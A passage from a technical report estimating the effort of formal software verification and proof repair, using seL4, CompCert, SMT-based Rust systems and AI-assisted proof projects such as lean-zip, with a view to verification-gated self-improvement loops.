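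| Small Rust system | Verus | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 8.3 | – |
| Larger Rust system | Verus | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 | 4.6 | – |

Heiser gives person-years only for seL4, so the data on proof length are much better than the data on labour. Ironclad and the two Rust systems relied on SMT-based verifiers, and two of those three have the lowest ratios of proof to code. This looks like evidence that automation has reduced verification effort several-fold since seL4, and the paper that prompted Heiser's post presented its figures in a way that suggested the same.

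The counts are less certain than they look. That paper reported 7.5 lines of proof per line of code for the larger Rust system, but the figures its authors later gave Heiser yield a ratio of 2.3. For seL4, dividing the hand-written proof by all the C code gives a ratio of 19. Dividing the full 200,000 lines of proof by only the 7,500 lines of C that the proof covers, which exclude 1,200 lines of start-up code, gives 27.

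### Why the ratio of proof to code misleads

Heiser's objection goes beyond sloppy counting. He calls the proof-to-code ratio "a meaningless metric", and he shows why with a function that sorts a list of whole numbers. A complete specification of sorting has five conditions:

1. The result is a list of whole numbers.
2. It has the same length as the input.
3. Each number is at least as large as the one before it.
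4. Every number in the result occurs in the input.
5. Every number occurs as often in the result as in the input.

The third condition expresses what most people mean by "sorted", so a team could stop there. But a function that ignores the values in its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on up to the right length also meets the first three conditions. Given the list 5, 2, 9, it would return 0, 1, 2. The fourth condition rules that out but permits a function that turns 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1, replacing a one with a zero. The fifth condition excludes all the remaining wrong answers.

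The code is the same in all three cases. Suppose it has 10 lines, and that the proofs of the first three, the first four and all five conditions take 10, 30 and 100 lines. The ratio of proof to code then rises from 1 to 3 to 10, and a reader who took a low ratio as a sign of efficiency would prefer the first proof, which lets the function return the wrong numbers. This mistake would be serious in a verification-gated loop, because a gate with a thin specification looks efficient but accepts bad changes.

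The ratio can also change when the specification stays the same. Many sorting methods satisfy all five conditions, and some need far more code than others. If a fast method has five times as much code as a simple one and needs three times as much proof, its ratio is lower even though it took more work to prove.

Heiser therefore compares proof with specification. On that measure, seL4 needs 34 lines of proof per line of specification, CertiKOS needs 68, and the three solver-based systems need 4.6 to 9.5. He is cautious about this ratio too, because comparing ratios makes sense only if the two quantities grow in proportion. A square field twice as wide as another has four times the area, so its ratio of area to width is twice as high, but its owner doesn't use land less efficiently. The evidence suggests that proof and specification are related in a similar way.

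### Proof grows with the square of the specification

Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, examined 15,018 lemmas with about 215,000 lines of proof. The lemmas came from six bodies of proof, four from seL4 and two from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle proofs. They measured the size of a lemma's statement by the number of different definitions needed to express it. If a lemma mentions a scheduling queue, for example, the count includes the definitions of a thread and a priority if the definition of the queue uses them. They measured the size of a proof by the number of lines needed to prove the lemma, including the proofs of any other lemmas it relies on. In all six bodies of proof, proof size grew with the square of statement size.

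Proof effort can grow faster than the specification because every operation must preserve every invariant. A kernel with 10 operations and 10 invariants has 100 proof goals, and one with 20 of each has 400. Doubling the specification therefore quadruples the number of goals, even if no single goal becomes harder. seL4 has about 80 invariants on its executable specification alone, and the team had to show that every part of the kernel preserves them.

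The curves fit well within one project. The statement that seL4's abstract specification preserves its invariants uses 949 definitions that matter to the proof. The quadratic curve fitted to the lemmas of that part predicts about 34,900 lines of proof, and the actual proof has 32,214. The curves differ greatly between projects. One of the two archive proofs concerns a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Its correctness statement uses only 57 such definitions, but its proof has 21,788 lines. The coefficients of the six curves range from about 0.006 to 4.1 lines per squared definition, a factor of almost 700. The law can therefore predict how proof length will grow within a project, but an estimate for a new project needs a coefficient from a comparable system.

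According to *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, the quadratic fit is much weaker unless one leaves out definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses, and nobody knows for certain which those are until the proof is finished. The paper also reports that when other researchers looked at the whole archive, the quadratic pattern held for only about 50 of some 200 entries, although the entries that fitted best mostly concerned software verification. No formula works for every theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state and took more than three centuries to prove, and a programmer could embed it in a short program. Klein and colleagues expect estimates to work only for software whose specification is not mathematically deep and for which similar projects have left records.

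They also report two simpler relationships from seL4 that make the law easier to use. The length of each kernel call's specification rises in proportion to the length of its C code, and proof effort rises in proportion to proof length. A standard industrial method that counts a call's functions from the user manual hardly predicted the size of its code. A draft of the formal specification, or failing that the existing code, is therefore a much better basis for an estimate than an informal description of the system.

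Dividing the length of each proof in the table by the square of the length of its specification, both in thousands of lines, gives a rough coefficient for each system. The coefficients for seL4 (6.9) and SeKVM (8.3) are close, although seL4's proof is seven times as long. The coefficient is 2.7 for Ironclad and 2.1 for the larger Rust system, so by this measure the solver-based tools cut the length of a proof to about a third. Heiser estimates a factor of five from lines drawn through the same points on a graph, but does not claim that the lines are good predictors. Either way, the improvement is smaller than the eightfold gap in proof-to-code ratios between seL4 and the larger Rust system.

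Two systems don't fit the pattern. The small Rust system has a coefficient of 14, twice seL4's. Heiser suspects that any proof takes some fixed and proportional effort, which dominates when the specification is only 600 lines long. CertiKOS has a coefficient of 48, which he finds surprising. Concurrency is a likely explanation, since CertiKOS is known for its proofs about code that runs on several processors at once, whereas the seL4 team limited its proof to a single processor because reasoning about concurrent programs is much harder.

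### When splitting a system makes the proof cheaper

If cost grows with the square of the specification, dividing a system into parts should save work. Heiser gives the argument in its simplest form. Let S be the length of the specification, and let the cost of the proof be

V = c · S²

Split the system into k independent modules, each with a specification of length S/k. One module then costs

c · (S/k)² = V/k²

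and all k of them together cost

k · V/k² = V/k

For a specification of 5,000 lines and a coefficient of 7, with sizes in thousands of lines as above, an undivided proof needs 7 × 5² = 175 thousand lines. If the specification is split into five modules of 1,000 lines, each module needs a 7,000-line proof. The total is 35,000 lines, a fifth of the undivided proof's length.

As Heiser points out, this is too optimistic, because the specifications of the parts are almost certainly longer in total than the specification of the whole. Each module has to state what it promises its neighbours and what it expects from them. Suppose this adds a length i to every module. The total cost becomes

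k · c · (S/k + i)²

If i is 100 lines, the five modules need about 42,000 lines instead of 35,000. Further splitting reduces the total until k = S/i, where a module's own specification is as long as the interface text it carries. Here that means 50 modules and 14,000 lines, or 8% of the undivided total, while the simple formula gives 2%. These totals exclude the proof that the modules together do what the whole system should.

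seL4 gains little from this. Heiser jokingly defines a microkernel as "the black gunk that's left" once the easy parts of an operating system are gone, and he reports that in seL4 almost everything depends on everything else. The way the kernel reuses memory shows why. Before it hands a block of memory to a new owner, it must be sure that nothing anywhere still refers to the old contents. Searching the whole system each time would be slow, so seL4 makes a quick comparison between neighbouring entries in one data structure. The comparison is enough only because a set of invariants guarantees that any live object leaves a trace in that structure. Every operation in the kernel has to preserve those invariants, including operations that have nothing to do with memory reuse. The design makes the kernel fast, and it spreads the proof over the entire code.

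In Heiser's experience, kernels described as similar to seL4 but easier to verify have always given up some generality or performance. He therefore doubts that anybody will soon verify something truly like seL4 with much less effort, and doubts even more that an SMT-based verifier could do it. Klein expected application code, and even the parts of an operating system that run as ordinary programs, to be much better targets for verification than microkernels, which lack modularity and strong internal abstractions.

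CompCert supports his claim. The compiler translates a program in stages through eleven languages, from C to assembly code. Each stage has its own theorem that the output behaves like the input, and together these theorems show that the whole translation preserves behaviour. Changing a representation in one stage does not affect the invariants of a stage five steps later. CompCert's coefficient is 1.8, the lowest of the seven, although its proofs were written by hand in a proof assistant.

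### Making an estimate for a new system

An estimate should start from the length of the specification. If only the code exists, the table gives a rough conversion from lines of code to lines of specification. seL4, SeKVM, Ironclad and the larger Rust system each have about half a line of specification per line of code. CertiKOS has a fifth of a line and the small Rust system has more than one, so the conversion alone can be wrong by a factor of two.

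The next step is to choose a comparable system. A memory manager or job scheduler, in which many operations share the same data, resembles seL4. A compiler, or any other program that works in stages, resembles CompCert. A library of separate numerical routines resembles a collection of small systems. Code that runs on many processors at once may resemble CertiKOS, and its estimate should have a much wider range.

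The next step is to convert proof length into labour. The seL4 team wrote about 14,000 lines per person-year in the first step of its proof and 18,000 in the second. CompCert took 4 person-years for 50,000 lines, or 12,500 per person-year, counting the compiler and the specification along with the proof. These rates are surprisingly close for projects in different countries and with different tools. But both come from experts, and they are weak evidence about work with an SMT-based verifier, where a line may take more or less thought.

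With the coefficients of seL4 and SeKVM, a tightly connected system of 10,000 lines with a 5,000-line specification would need a proof of 170,000 to 210,000 lines, which is 9 to 17 person-years at the rates above. A team that had just verified a similar system might need little more than half that effort, if the seL4 team's forecast of 6 person-years instead of 11 is right. The coefficients of Ironclad and the larger Rust system give 50,000 to 70,000 lines, or perhaps 3 to 5 person-years, if the solver can handle such a system at all. If the system is also concurrent, CertiKOS is the only project to estimate from. Its coefficient is seven times seL4's and comes from a specification of only 1,400 lines, so extending it to 5,000 would be little better than a guess.

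For a library of 20 separate routines, each with a 100-line specification, the square law would predict only a few dozen lines of proof per routine. That is far too few, because the law leaves out the fixed overhead that Heiser suspects in the small Rust system. A plain ratio is safer for specifications this small. At the 5 to 8 lines of proof per line of specification found in the two Rust systems, the whole library would need about 9,000 to 17,000 lines of proof, or roughly half a person-year to a little over one.

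Both examples assume that the tools already exist. The seL4 team spent 9 person-years on a formal model of C, proof automation and libraries before it could reach its later rates, almost as much as it spent on the kernel proof. A developer whose programs run on a new kind of chip may need to do a similar amount of work, because proving anything about the code requires a formal description of what the chip's instructions do. A self-improvement loop does this work once for each chip and can reuse it for every routine it later verifies. The person-year figures also assume human provers, and AI-written proofs may change the effort per line far more than the number of lines.

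## Estimating the cost of re-proving after each change

A verification-gated loop needs its first proof only once, but it needs re-proof effort, the work of restoring the proof, every time the program changes. If each repair took a tenth of the original effort, ten changes would double the total. The seL4 team kept a rough record of its repairs, and by 2026 some projects were using AI agents to repair proofs.

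### How a change breaks a proof

Suppose again that a small kernel has 10 operations and 10 invariants. Each of its 100 proof goals is to show that if every invariant holds before a particular operation runs, a particular invariant still holds afterwards. The effort of re-proving after a change depends on how many of these goals the change affects.

Suppose a system has ten operations and ten invariants, and the engineer must prove that each operation preserves each invariant, which gives a hundred goals. If the engineer rewrites one operation to make it faster, they have to revisit the ten goals about that operation but not the other ninety. Adding a data structure with its own invariant creates ten new goals, one per operation, even for operations that never touch the structure. In seL4, for example, Klein and colleagues had to prove an invariant about the scheduler's linked lists for the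 whole kernel, because a stray pointer write anywhere could damage a list. A change that makes an existing invariant false takes the most work, because the engineer has to find a true replacement and prove it for all ten operations. They also have to recheck the other ninety goals, because any of those proofs may have assumed the old invariant.

A code change can also break proofs through the lemmas they use. A proof that uses a lemma depends only on the lemma's statement, so if the engineer can prove the same statement about the new code, the proofs that use it don't need to change. If the statement has to change, every proof that uses it may fail, and so may the proofs that use those.

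### What changes to seL4 cost

Klein and colleagues caution that they could not precisely measure how much effort changes required. But they altered the kernel repeatedly while verifying it and recorded the effort the larger repairs took.

| Change | Size of the change | Effort to restore the proof | Share of earlier proof effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local optimisation with the same behaviour | Small | Low, roughly in proportion to the change | – |
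| New system call that batches existing ones | One day to design and write | Under 1 person-week | – |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the Haskell prototype modified, 37% added | 1.5 to 2 person-years | 32% |
| Reply capabilities | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year | 17% |

The first row is the most encouraging for a verification-gated loop because local optimisations would be the easiest changes to state as theorems. They take little effort to re-prove because the specification stays the same. The engineer proves that the new C function still meets the old specification, and every theorem about the specification still holds.

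The last row shows that a small change can require a lot of proof work. In seL4, a capability is a token that identifies an object and gives its holder the right to use it. The team added reply capabilities, another optimisation, so that one program could answer another's request more efficiently. The new tokens violated key invariants about how the kernel used capabilities, and the change's share of the proof effort was more than three times its share of the code. The much larger set of features in the third row needed only minor adjustments to existing invariants. Its proof effort came from many new invariants, which the team had to prove for the old code as well as the new.

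If one person-year was 17% of the effort, the base was about 6 person-years, not the 11 that the finished proof took. As a share of those 11 person-years, the reply capabilities took about 9%, the larger features 14% to 18%, and the new system call at most 0.2%. The system call's proof could still have taken several times as long as its one day of design and coding.

The effort needed to re-prove a system can depend as much on how engineers approach a change as on the change itself. Researchers at UNSW Sydney have been extending seL4 with time protection, which stops programs from leaking information through how long operations take. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), this work broke the existing correctness proofs in many places until the team rethought how to verify a key part and removed the main cause of the breakage.

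According to Klein and colleagues, verifying a kernel also removes the need to fix implementation bugs, which are a frequent reason for changing ordinary software. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defect in verified code since 2009.

### How far proofs trailed the code

seL4's developers have continued to add processors and features, and the proofs have often arrived years later. The team announced the functional correctness proof for 64-bit RISC-V processors in June 2020, in *RISC-V (RV64) is the third ISA with verified seL4*. Heiser (2022) lists what followed: a proof about the compiled binary in May 2021, integrity in July and confidentiality in December. Extending the full set of theorems to one new processor family therefore took another eighteen months after the main proof.

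The 64-bit Arm version, AArch64, took longer. Its proofs were still incomplete when Heiser answered readers' comments on microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021). The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reported in 2026 that Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, had proved confidentiality for AArch64, which completed its security proofs. The AArch64 kernel manages virtual processors and floating-point units, whose contents sit in physical registers and may persist when the kernel switches between programs. Proofcraft needed new techniques to prove that nothing leaks this way.

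The longest clearly documented delay is in the proof of the mixed-criticality scheduler, which lets safety-critical and ordinary tasks share a processor by capping the time each can use. An old version of the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Project Roadmap* describes the scheduler's main programming interface as stable and available but defers the proof to the end of 2020. Proofcraft finished the functional correctness proof for RISC-V in 2026, more than five years later. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists the AArch64 proof as still under way in July, and the Foundation's *Development Roadmap* puts the end of the C-level proofs in the third quarter of 2027.

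Verification of multicore support is further behind. seL4 can run on several cores, but Lewis (2024), in *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, noted that the kernel's high assurance holds only on a single core. An earlier attempt to verify the multicore version was on hold for lack of funding, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Multicore seL4 Verification*. The current plan is to run a separate copy of the kernel on each core, and the roadmap schedules verification of that design to finish in the third quarter of 2028, nineteen years after the first proof.

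These dates overstate the work involved, because a lack of money often delayed it. Heiser wrote in 2021 that the scheduler's verification was not fully funded. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation*, Proofcraft later used a donation from the company XCalibyte to set up the framework for proving the scheduler version's roughly 500 C functions, and then had to look for more money. An AI developer with a large budget would avoid such funding delays.

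seL4's users could also run the new code before anybody had proved it correct, which a verification-gated loop would not allow. They took on some risk by doing so. Release 16.0.0 fixed a flaw in an unverified Intel configuration that let a malicious virtual machine, with help from the program managing it, run its own code inside the kernel. A strict gate would have avoided that exposure, but it would also have kept the mixed-criticality scheduler out of use for those five years.

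### How much of the proof was redone

Xu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, counted about 70,000 goals in the finished proof of seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of C, and about 140,000 distinct goals across the repository's whole history. So about half of the goals ever stated were later replaced or dropped.

Code changes account for only some of the discarded goals. Xu and colleagues also mention correcting flaws in the formalisation itself, and engineers reword lemmas to tidy up. However, the count leaves out cases where a goal kept its wording but needed a new proof, and it treats all goals alike, although a discarded goal may have needed one line of proof or several hundred. The best reading is that revising seL4's proofs has produced about as many goals as the finished version contains.

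Meanwhile the proof kept growing. Klein described it in 2016 as a jungle of 500,000 lines, and one of his slides quoted a colleague's conclusion that "Verification is fast, maintenance is forever." By March 2026 it had passed a million lines, according to Heiser's *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics*, while the kernel had only 10,000 to 12,000. The extra proof covers additional processors and security properties, and any part of it that a change affects needs repair.

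### Repairing proofs by hand and with AI

To repair a proof, an engineer runs it against the new code and looks at the first step that fails. The step may refer to a definition that has moved or changed shape, which takes only a small edit to the proof to fix. The lemma may no longer be true as stated, so the engineer has to work out what is true now and update everything that relied on it. Or the new code may be wrong, which the gate exists to detect. Much of the skill lies in telling these cases apart, because they can all produce the same error message.

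Proof engineers have traditionally tried to avoid repairs by organising proofs so that changes stay local. ImperialViolet (2026), in a post about Lean and the compression format Zstandard, suggests that AI may remove much of the need for this. If AI can update a proof to match changed code with little effort, untidy proofs that often break become tolerable.

Results on seL4 itself suggest that AI can do a large part of the work but not all of it. Wizwand's *Automated Theorem Proving on seL4* (2026), a leaderboard, lists an AI prover called Stepwise that proved 77.6% of a set of seL4 theorems in March 2026. Sledgehammer, which calls automatic provers from inside Isabelle, proved 40.3%, and two earlier AI systems each proved less than 8%. Repair differs from this test in two ways. The old proof is available as a guide, which should make repair easier. But the test supplies the right statement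 for each theorem, whereas after a change breaks an invariant, whoever repairs the proof must first work out the new statement.

Larger projects have used AI to repair proofs. Slides from Lean describe the verification of a borrow checker for the programming language Move. This tool checks that programs use references to memory safely. Anthropic's model Claude repaired the proofs, and the project took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months. That is a speed-up of roughly four to five times, but the figure does not separate repairs from the rest of the work, and it depends on a guess about how long the slower alternative would have taken.

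Microsoft's SymCrypt, a cryptographic library, may be closer to what a self-improvement loop needs. Engineers keep rewriting its routines to use processor-specific instructions, and the proofs adapt to the rewrites, according to *Lean: Machine-Checked Mathematics and AI Collaboration*. The team members report that they can verify code faster than they can write it. Cryptographic routines have precise specifications and depend little on each other, so the result is better evidence about GPU kernels than about operating-system kernels.

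Part of the remaining effort comes from how agents edit proofs. Most treat a proof as a text file, so each edit shifts the lines below it and the agent has to find the proof's errors again. Xu and colleagues built an agent that instead edits a tree in which every step sits next to the goal it has to prove. They compared it with Amazon's Isabelle agent on problems that both solved, and it made 3.9 to 8.9 times fewer tool calls and finished 1.4 to 2.0 times faster. The comparison covered new proofs, but repair involves even more moving around in existing text.

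### lean-zip

The clearest example of a loop that keeps a theorem and changes the program is lean-zip, a compression library written in Lean. Kim Morrison, a core developer of Lean, leads the project, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has done much of the programming. Its central theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

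One published Lean theorem states that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for every compression level and every input smaller than 1 GiB. The theorem refers to the compression and decompression functions but not to how they work, so an agent can replace the search for repeated passages, or the way the program packs bits into bytes, without changing the theorem's statement. Such a change breaks the lemmas that the proof depends on, and the agent has to rebuild them until Lean accepts the same theorem about the new program.

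Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes agents making many successive changes, with Lean checking the proof after each one and benchmarks showing whether it had helped. In a July 2026 benchmark, lean-zip compressed a 212 MB collection of files in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust implementation took 5.77 seconds, so lean-zip processed about 26% more data per second. Other highly optimised libraries were faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

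By May 2026 the project had taken about 660 Claude Code sessions and about 653 merges, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), or roughly one accepted change per session, including any proof work the change required. This ratio is only a rough guide to repair effort, because many of the sessions went into writing the library and its first proofs. Still, if a typical repair had taken even 5% of the effort of the first proof, several hundred repairs would have taken far more effort than everything else in the project.

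The theorem's size limit is different in the version on Lean's slides from June 2026, and a person has to decide whether a change like that is acceptable. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the files get smaller or that other programs can read them. A "compressor" and "decompressor" that each returned their input unchanged would satisfy the equation, so tests and benchmarks have to establish both properties.

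Code outside the theorem gets no protection either. *Who watches the watchers* reports on 105 million runs of fuzzing, which feeds a program many automatically generated inputs. The runs found two bugs, both outside what the proof covers. One was in the ZIP archive reader, which had no theorems. The reader reserved as much memory as the file's header specified without checking the size, so a malicious file could exhaust the machine's memory.

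### Whether a fixed theorem speeds up optimisation

Lorica concludes from lean-zip that proofs can make AI programming faster as well as safer. Agents can try bold rewrites because Lean rejects any that break the guarantee, and no human has to inspect each version.

In *FizzBuzz at the Frontier*, Gopinathan (2026) had agents write and verify an assembly program for FizzBuzz, a counting game that programmers have turned into a speed contest. One Lean theorem covers every byte the program prints on up to 64 threads. Once they had a verified version, the agents tuned its 1,053 lines until the slowest run reached 334 GB per second. The human record, from 2024, was 224 GB per second. Newer hardware could explain some of the gap, but the program also beat the best human entry on the same machine.

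On a much smaller scale, *Provably safe EVM optimizations that compilers won't do* describes three AI-written optimisations of an 86-byte Ethereum program, each with a proof that the optimised program is equivalent to the original. The first replaced a two-byte instruction with a one-byte instruction in nine places, cutting the program to 77 bytes. Compilers don't make such optimisations, and a programmer might hesitate to make them by hand without a proof.

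None of these projects had a control group in which the same agents worked on the same program with only tests to satisfy, so the speed gains may be due more to the agents than to the theorem. Whether proof saves time depends on what it replaces. Suppose an agent produces 20 candidates a day, a reviewer needs an hour for each, and repairing and checking the proof takes 10 minutes. Requiring a proof instead of a review then replaces 20 hours of human work with 3 hours 20 minutes of machine work. But if the alternative is an automatic test suite that runs in one minute, with no code review, the proof takes ten times as long per candidate. Its benefit is then that it keeps out bad changes that would otherwise take time to find and undo.

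A self-improvement loop can reduce proof effort by timing each candidate before repairing its proof. If only one candidate in ten is faster than the current version, the loop avoids nine out of ten repairs.

Proofs can also make new optimisations possible, such as the quick comparison that seL4 relies on before it reuses memory. But a later change that breaks an invariant behind such code requires a repair like the one for the reply capabilities.

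### One hundred changes in a row

Let P be the cost of the first proof and r the cost of each repair as a share of P. After n changes the total is

P · (1 + n · r)

The table applies this to 100 changes. The last column uses seL4's 11 person-years for P and assumes that ten engineers can divide every repair perfectly among themselves.

| Repair cost per change | All 100 repairs | Total including first proof | Time for the repairs with ten engineers |
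|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 × P | 2 × P | 1.1 years |
| 5% | 5 × P | 6 × P | 5.5 years |
| 20% | 20 × P | 21 × P | 22 years |

At 1%, the repairs take as much effort as the first proof. At 20%, they make up 95% of the total effort, so halving the effort of the first proof would reduce the total by less than 3%.

The calculation assumes that the proof stays the same size. If each change also made the proof 1% longer, and r were still a share of its current size, the 100 repairs would take 1.7, 8.5 and 34 times P instead of 1, 5 and 20.

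A constant rate also obscures how much seL4's repairs varied in size. If 97 of the 100 changes took a person-week each, the upper limit for the new system call, and three took a person-year each, as the reply capabilities did, the repairs would total about 5 person-years. That averages less than 0.5% of P per change, but the three large repairs would account for almost 60% of the work. A design that avoided the three broken invariants would save nearly 3 person-years, compared with about 2 from eliminating the work of all 97 small repairs.

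## Avoiding a fresh proof for every change

The estimates of repair effort above assume that every change needs some new proof work. Compiler writers faced the same problem long ago, because a compiler rewrites every program it compiles and nobody could write a new proof for each one. Their methods require most of the proof work only once, and the result applies to any number of optimisations. How much a verification-gated loop gains from these methods depends on which changes they cover and on how many changes it takes to save more work than the methods required up front.

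### Proving the optimiser once

An optimiser is itself a program, so an engineer can prove a theorem about it. Consider one that removes pointless arithmetic from formulas with two rules:

```
e + 0  →  e
e × 1  →  e
```

The theorem is that the simplified formula has the same value as the original, for every formula and every choice of values for its variables. The proof is by induction on the length of the formula. The optimiser leaves a single variable unchanged. For a longer formula, the induction hypothesis is that simplifying its parts preserves their values, and checking each of the two rules then takes a line of algebra. Because the theorem covers formulas of any length, the optimiser can run on new formulas indefinitely without another proof.

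CompCert's theorems about its separate stages are conditional. They guarantee that if the compiler produces an output, the output behaves like the source. A compiler that produced no output for any program would also satisfy this guarantee, so testing has to show that the compiler is useful.

Fiat Cryptography, a Rocq library, applies the idea to a narrower field. It generates code for arithmetic modulo large primes, which elliptic-curve cryptography uses heavily. Its developers proved the correctness of general templates for operations such as multiplication, and the tool specialises a template to whichever prime a cryptographic standard prescribes, so a new prime needs no new proof. According to Gross, Erbsen and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating Verified-Compiler Development with a Verified Rewriting Engine*, all major web browsers and mobile operating systems include routines that the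 library generated.

A proof that a compiler is correct covers every program it compiles, but only for that version of the compiler. If a self-improvement loop uses a verified compiler to speed up its other software, the speed-ups need no further proof. If the loop improves the compiler itself, for example by changing how a pass chooses registers, the proof of that pass breaks and somebody has to repair it.

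### Checking each output instead

Translation validation avoids that repair. It leaves the optimiser unproved and compares each output with its input. Tristan and Leroy (2008), in *Formal Verification of Translation Validators*, did this for instruction scheduling, which reorders instructions so that the processor can work on several at once. Here a scheduler has moved a slow multiplication forward:

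```
original          reordered
a := x + y        b := u × v
b := u × v        a := x + y
c := a + 1        c := a + 1
```

The validator runs both versions on symbols instead of numbers. Here x₀ is the starting value of x, and likewise for the other variables. Both versions end with a = x₀ + y₀, b = u₀ × v₀ and c = (x₀ + y₀) + 1, so the validator accepts the new order. If the scheduler had moved the last line to the top, c would have ended as a₀ + 1, and the validator would have rejected the result.

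Comparing only final values can miss a crash. The single instruction x := 1 gives x the same final value as the pair x := x / 0 and x := 1, but the pair crashes on the division. The validator therefore also lists every operation each version performs, and it accepts the new version only if every operation on its list is also on the old version's list.

Tristan and Leroy then proved in Rocq that whenever the validator accepts a pair of programs, the second behaves like the first. The scheduler doesn't appear in this theorem, so it can be written in any language, rely on guesses or random search, and occasionally produce wrong code. A loop could rewrite the scheduler a thousand times without any change to the proof. When the validator rejects an output, the loop keeps the unoptimised code.

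Designing, programming and proving two validators, one for reordering instructions within a block and one for reordering them across branches, took one person-year and about 11,000 lines. On nine small test programs, each check took between 0.47 and 830 milliseconds. Validation also exposed a real bug in the first version of one scheduler. Tristan and Leroy believed that proving the schedulers directly would have been much harder, though they had not tried it.

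The slowest checks came from writing out repeated subexpressions in full. If each line of a block doubles the result of the line before, the value after n lines expands to 2ⁿ terms, which is over a billion for n = 30. Storing each repeated subexpression once would solve this, but no suitable Rocq library existed at the time.

*CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) pairs a verified checker with an optimiser that makes random changes to machine instructions. The optimiser starts from code that Fiat Cryptography has generated and keeps a change if the program runs no slower on the actual processor. Each run tries 200,000 changes. The resulting code was on average 1.74 times as fast as GCC's output and 1.40 times as fast as Clang's.

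The checker for CryptOpt must recognize some algebraic equalities, because CryptOpt may replace (a + b) + c with (b + c) + a. It flattens each sum into a list of terms, sorts the list (here both become a, b, c), and gives the same label to expressions whose sorted lists match. Tristan and Leroy's validators compare expressions only by structure and would reject this change.

CryptOpt checks only the winning candidate from each run. Checking one candidate for the largest routine takes about 315 seconds, so checking all 200,000 would take two years. Checking one finished version of each of the 18 routines takes about 11 minutes in total, out of 20 to 40 hours for the whole process. Proof adds less than 1% to the time because the search discards nearly every candidate before the check.

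A validator can also extend an existing proof to new code. If somebody has proved that one implementation meets its specification, and the validator confirms that a faster one is equivalent to it, the faster one meets the specification too. Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues (2025) use equivalence checking in this way in *Proving Faster Implementations Faster*, to reuse one proof for differently optimised versions of the same cryptographic code.

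### What automatic checkers miss

Writing a validator for each kind of optimisation takes time, but a general-purpose solver can sometimes check the optimisations instead. Alive2 is the leading tool of this type for LLVM, the infrastructure that many modern compilers are built on. It translates the code before and after an optimisation into logical formulas, then uses an SMT solver to search for an input on which the optimised code behaves incorrectly. LLVM's developers use it to check optimisations before accepting them.

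*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes limits of Alive2. The tool works at fixed sizes, so a proof for 32-bit numbers doesn't carry over to 64-bit ones. It also checks loops only up to a set number of passes. The shortcut in the summing routine from earlier in this report first fails at n = 4,294,967,296, so a checker that followed the loop for a hundred passes would find no difference.

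The third limit is time. Alive2 failed to prove within two hours that, for 32-bit numbers, dividing x by y, rounding down and multiplying by y again never gives more than x. The claim follows from simple algebra, but the solver turns each operation into a circuit of logic gates, which hides that algebra.

Alive2 proved 20 of 30 valid optimisations at fixed sizes. Its usual success rate may be different, because Liao and colleagues chose half of the 30 specifically because Alive2 could not finish them in ten seconds. It proved each of the other 15 in less than a second.

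For the hard cases, Trivet has a language model write a Lean proof for each optimisation. It proved all 30, as well as 30 more that hold for every size of number. Trivet generates the routine parts of each proof automatically and leaves the model only the steps specific to the optimisation. On cases the model could also solve without this help, the average cost fell from $13.23 to $1.47.

Its one failure involved two pieces of code that seem equivalent but aren't. The optimisation replaced a loop that adds x to a total n times with the product x × n. LLVM has a special value called poison, which represents the result of an invalid operation and makes anything computed from it poison too. If n is 0 and x is poison, the loop returns 0 because it never uses x, but the product is poison, so the replacement is wrong. Trivet didn't find this counterexample in its five attempts and left the case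 undecided.

### Rewriting with a library of proven rules

An engineer can also split the optimiser into a set of rules and a general engine that finds places where a rule applies. The engine needs one proof, and each rule needs its own. Adding a rule doesn't break any earlier proof, whereas changing an ordinary verified pass can break many lemmas.

Gross and colleagues built such an engine in Rocq for Fiat Cryptography. They illustrate it with a function that multiplies each number in a list by its position, counting from 0, and then computes running totals. For a list of four unknown numbers a, b, c and d, a direct translation would perform four multiplications and four additions. The engine applies these proven rules, along with others that unfold the list operations:

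```
0 + n  →  n        n × 0  →  0
n + 0  →  n        n × 1  →  n
```

The code that remains has two multiplications and two additions:

```
s := b + c × 2
t := s + d × 3
result: t, s, b, 0
```

The user supplies the rules as ordinary theorems, and a single command assembles them into a compiler with a proof of correctness. The new engine ran about 1,000 times faster than Fiat Cryptography's old one. Speed matters because the generated functions can contain thousands of variables, and in earlier systems that wrote a separate proof for every run, running time grew at least with the square of that number. The old engine ran out of time on P-384, one of the three most widely used curves, but the new one compiled it.

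Machine learning compilers already work by rewriting programs. XLA, the compiler behind much of Google's AI software, has hundreds of rules for rewriting computations on tensors, which are arrays with any number of axes (a list has one and a matrix has two). In *TensorRight*, Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025) considered 175 of these rules, expressed 121 in a formal language and proved 115 correct for tensors with any number of axes of any length. Nearly every proof took less than a second of solver time.

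Proving a rule for one number of axes isn't enough. Suppose that one program keeps the first half of a tensor along each axis and another keeps every second entry. Both then set to zero every entry whose positions, counted from 0, are all at least 1. On the list p, q, r, s, the first program keeps p, q and the second keeps p, r, and after the zeroing both return p, 0. On a 4 × 4 matrix Y, each program keeps a 2 × 2 block, and the zeroing clears only its bottom-right corner:

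```
first half         every second entry
Y₀₀  Y₀₁           Y₀₀  Y₀₂
Y₁₀  0             Y₂₀  0
```

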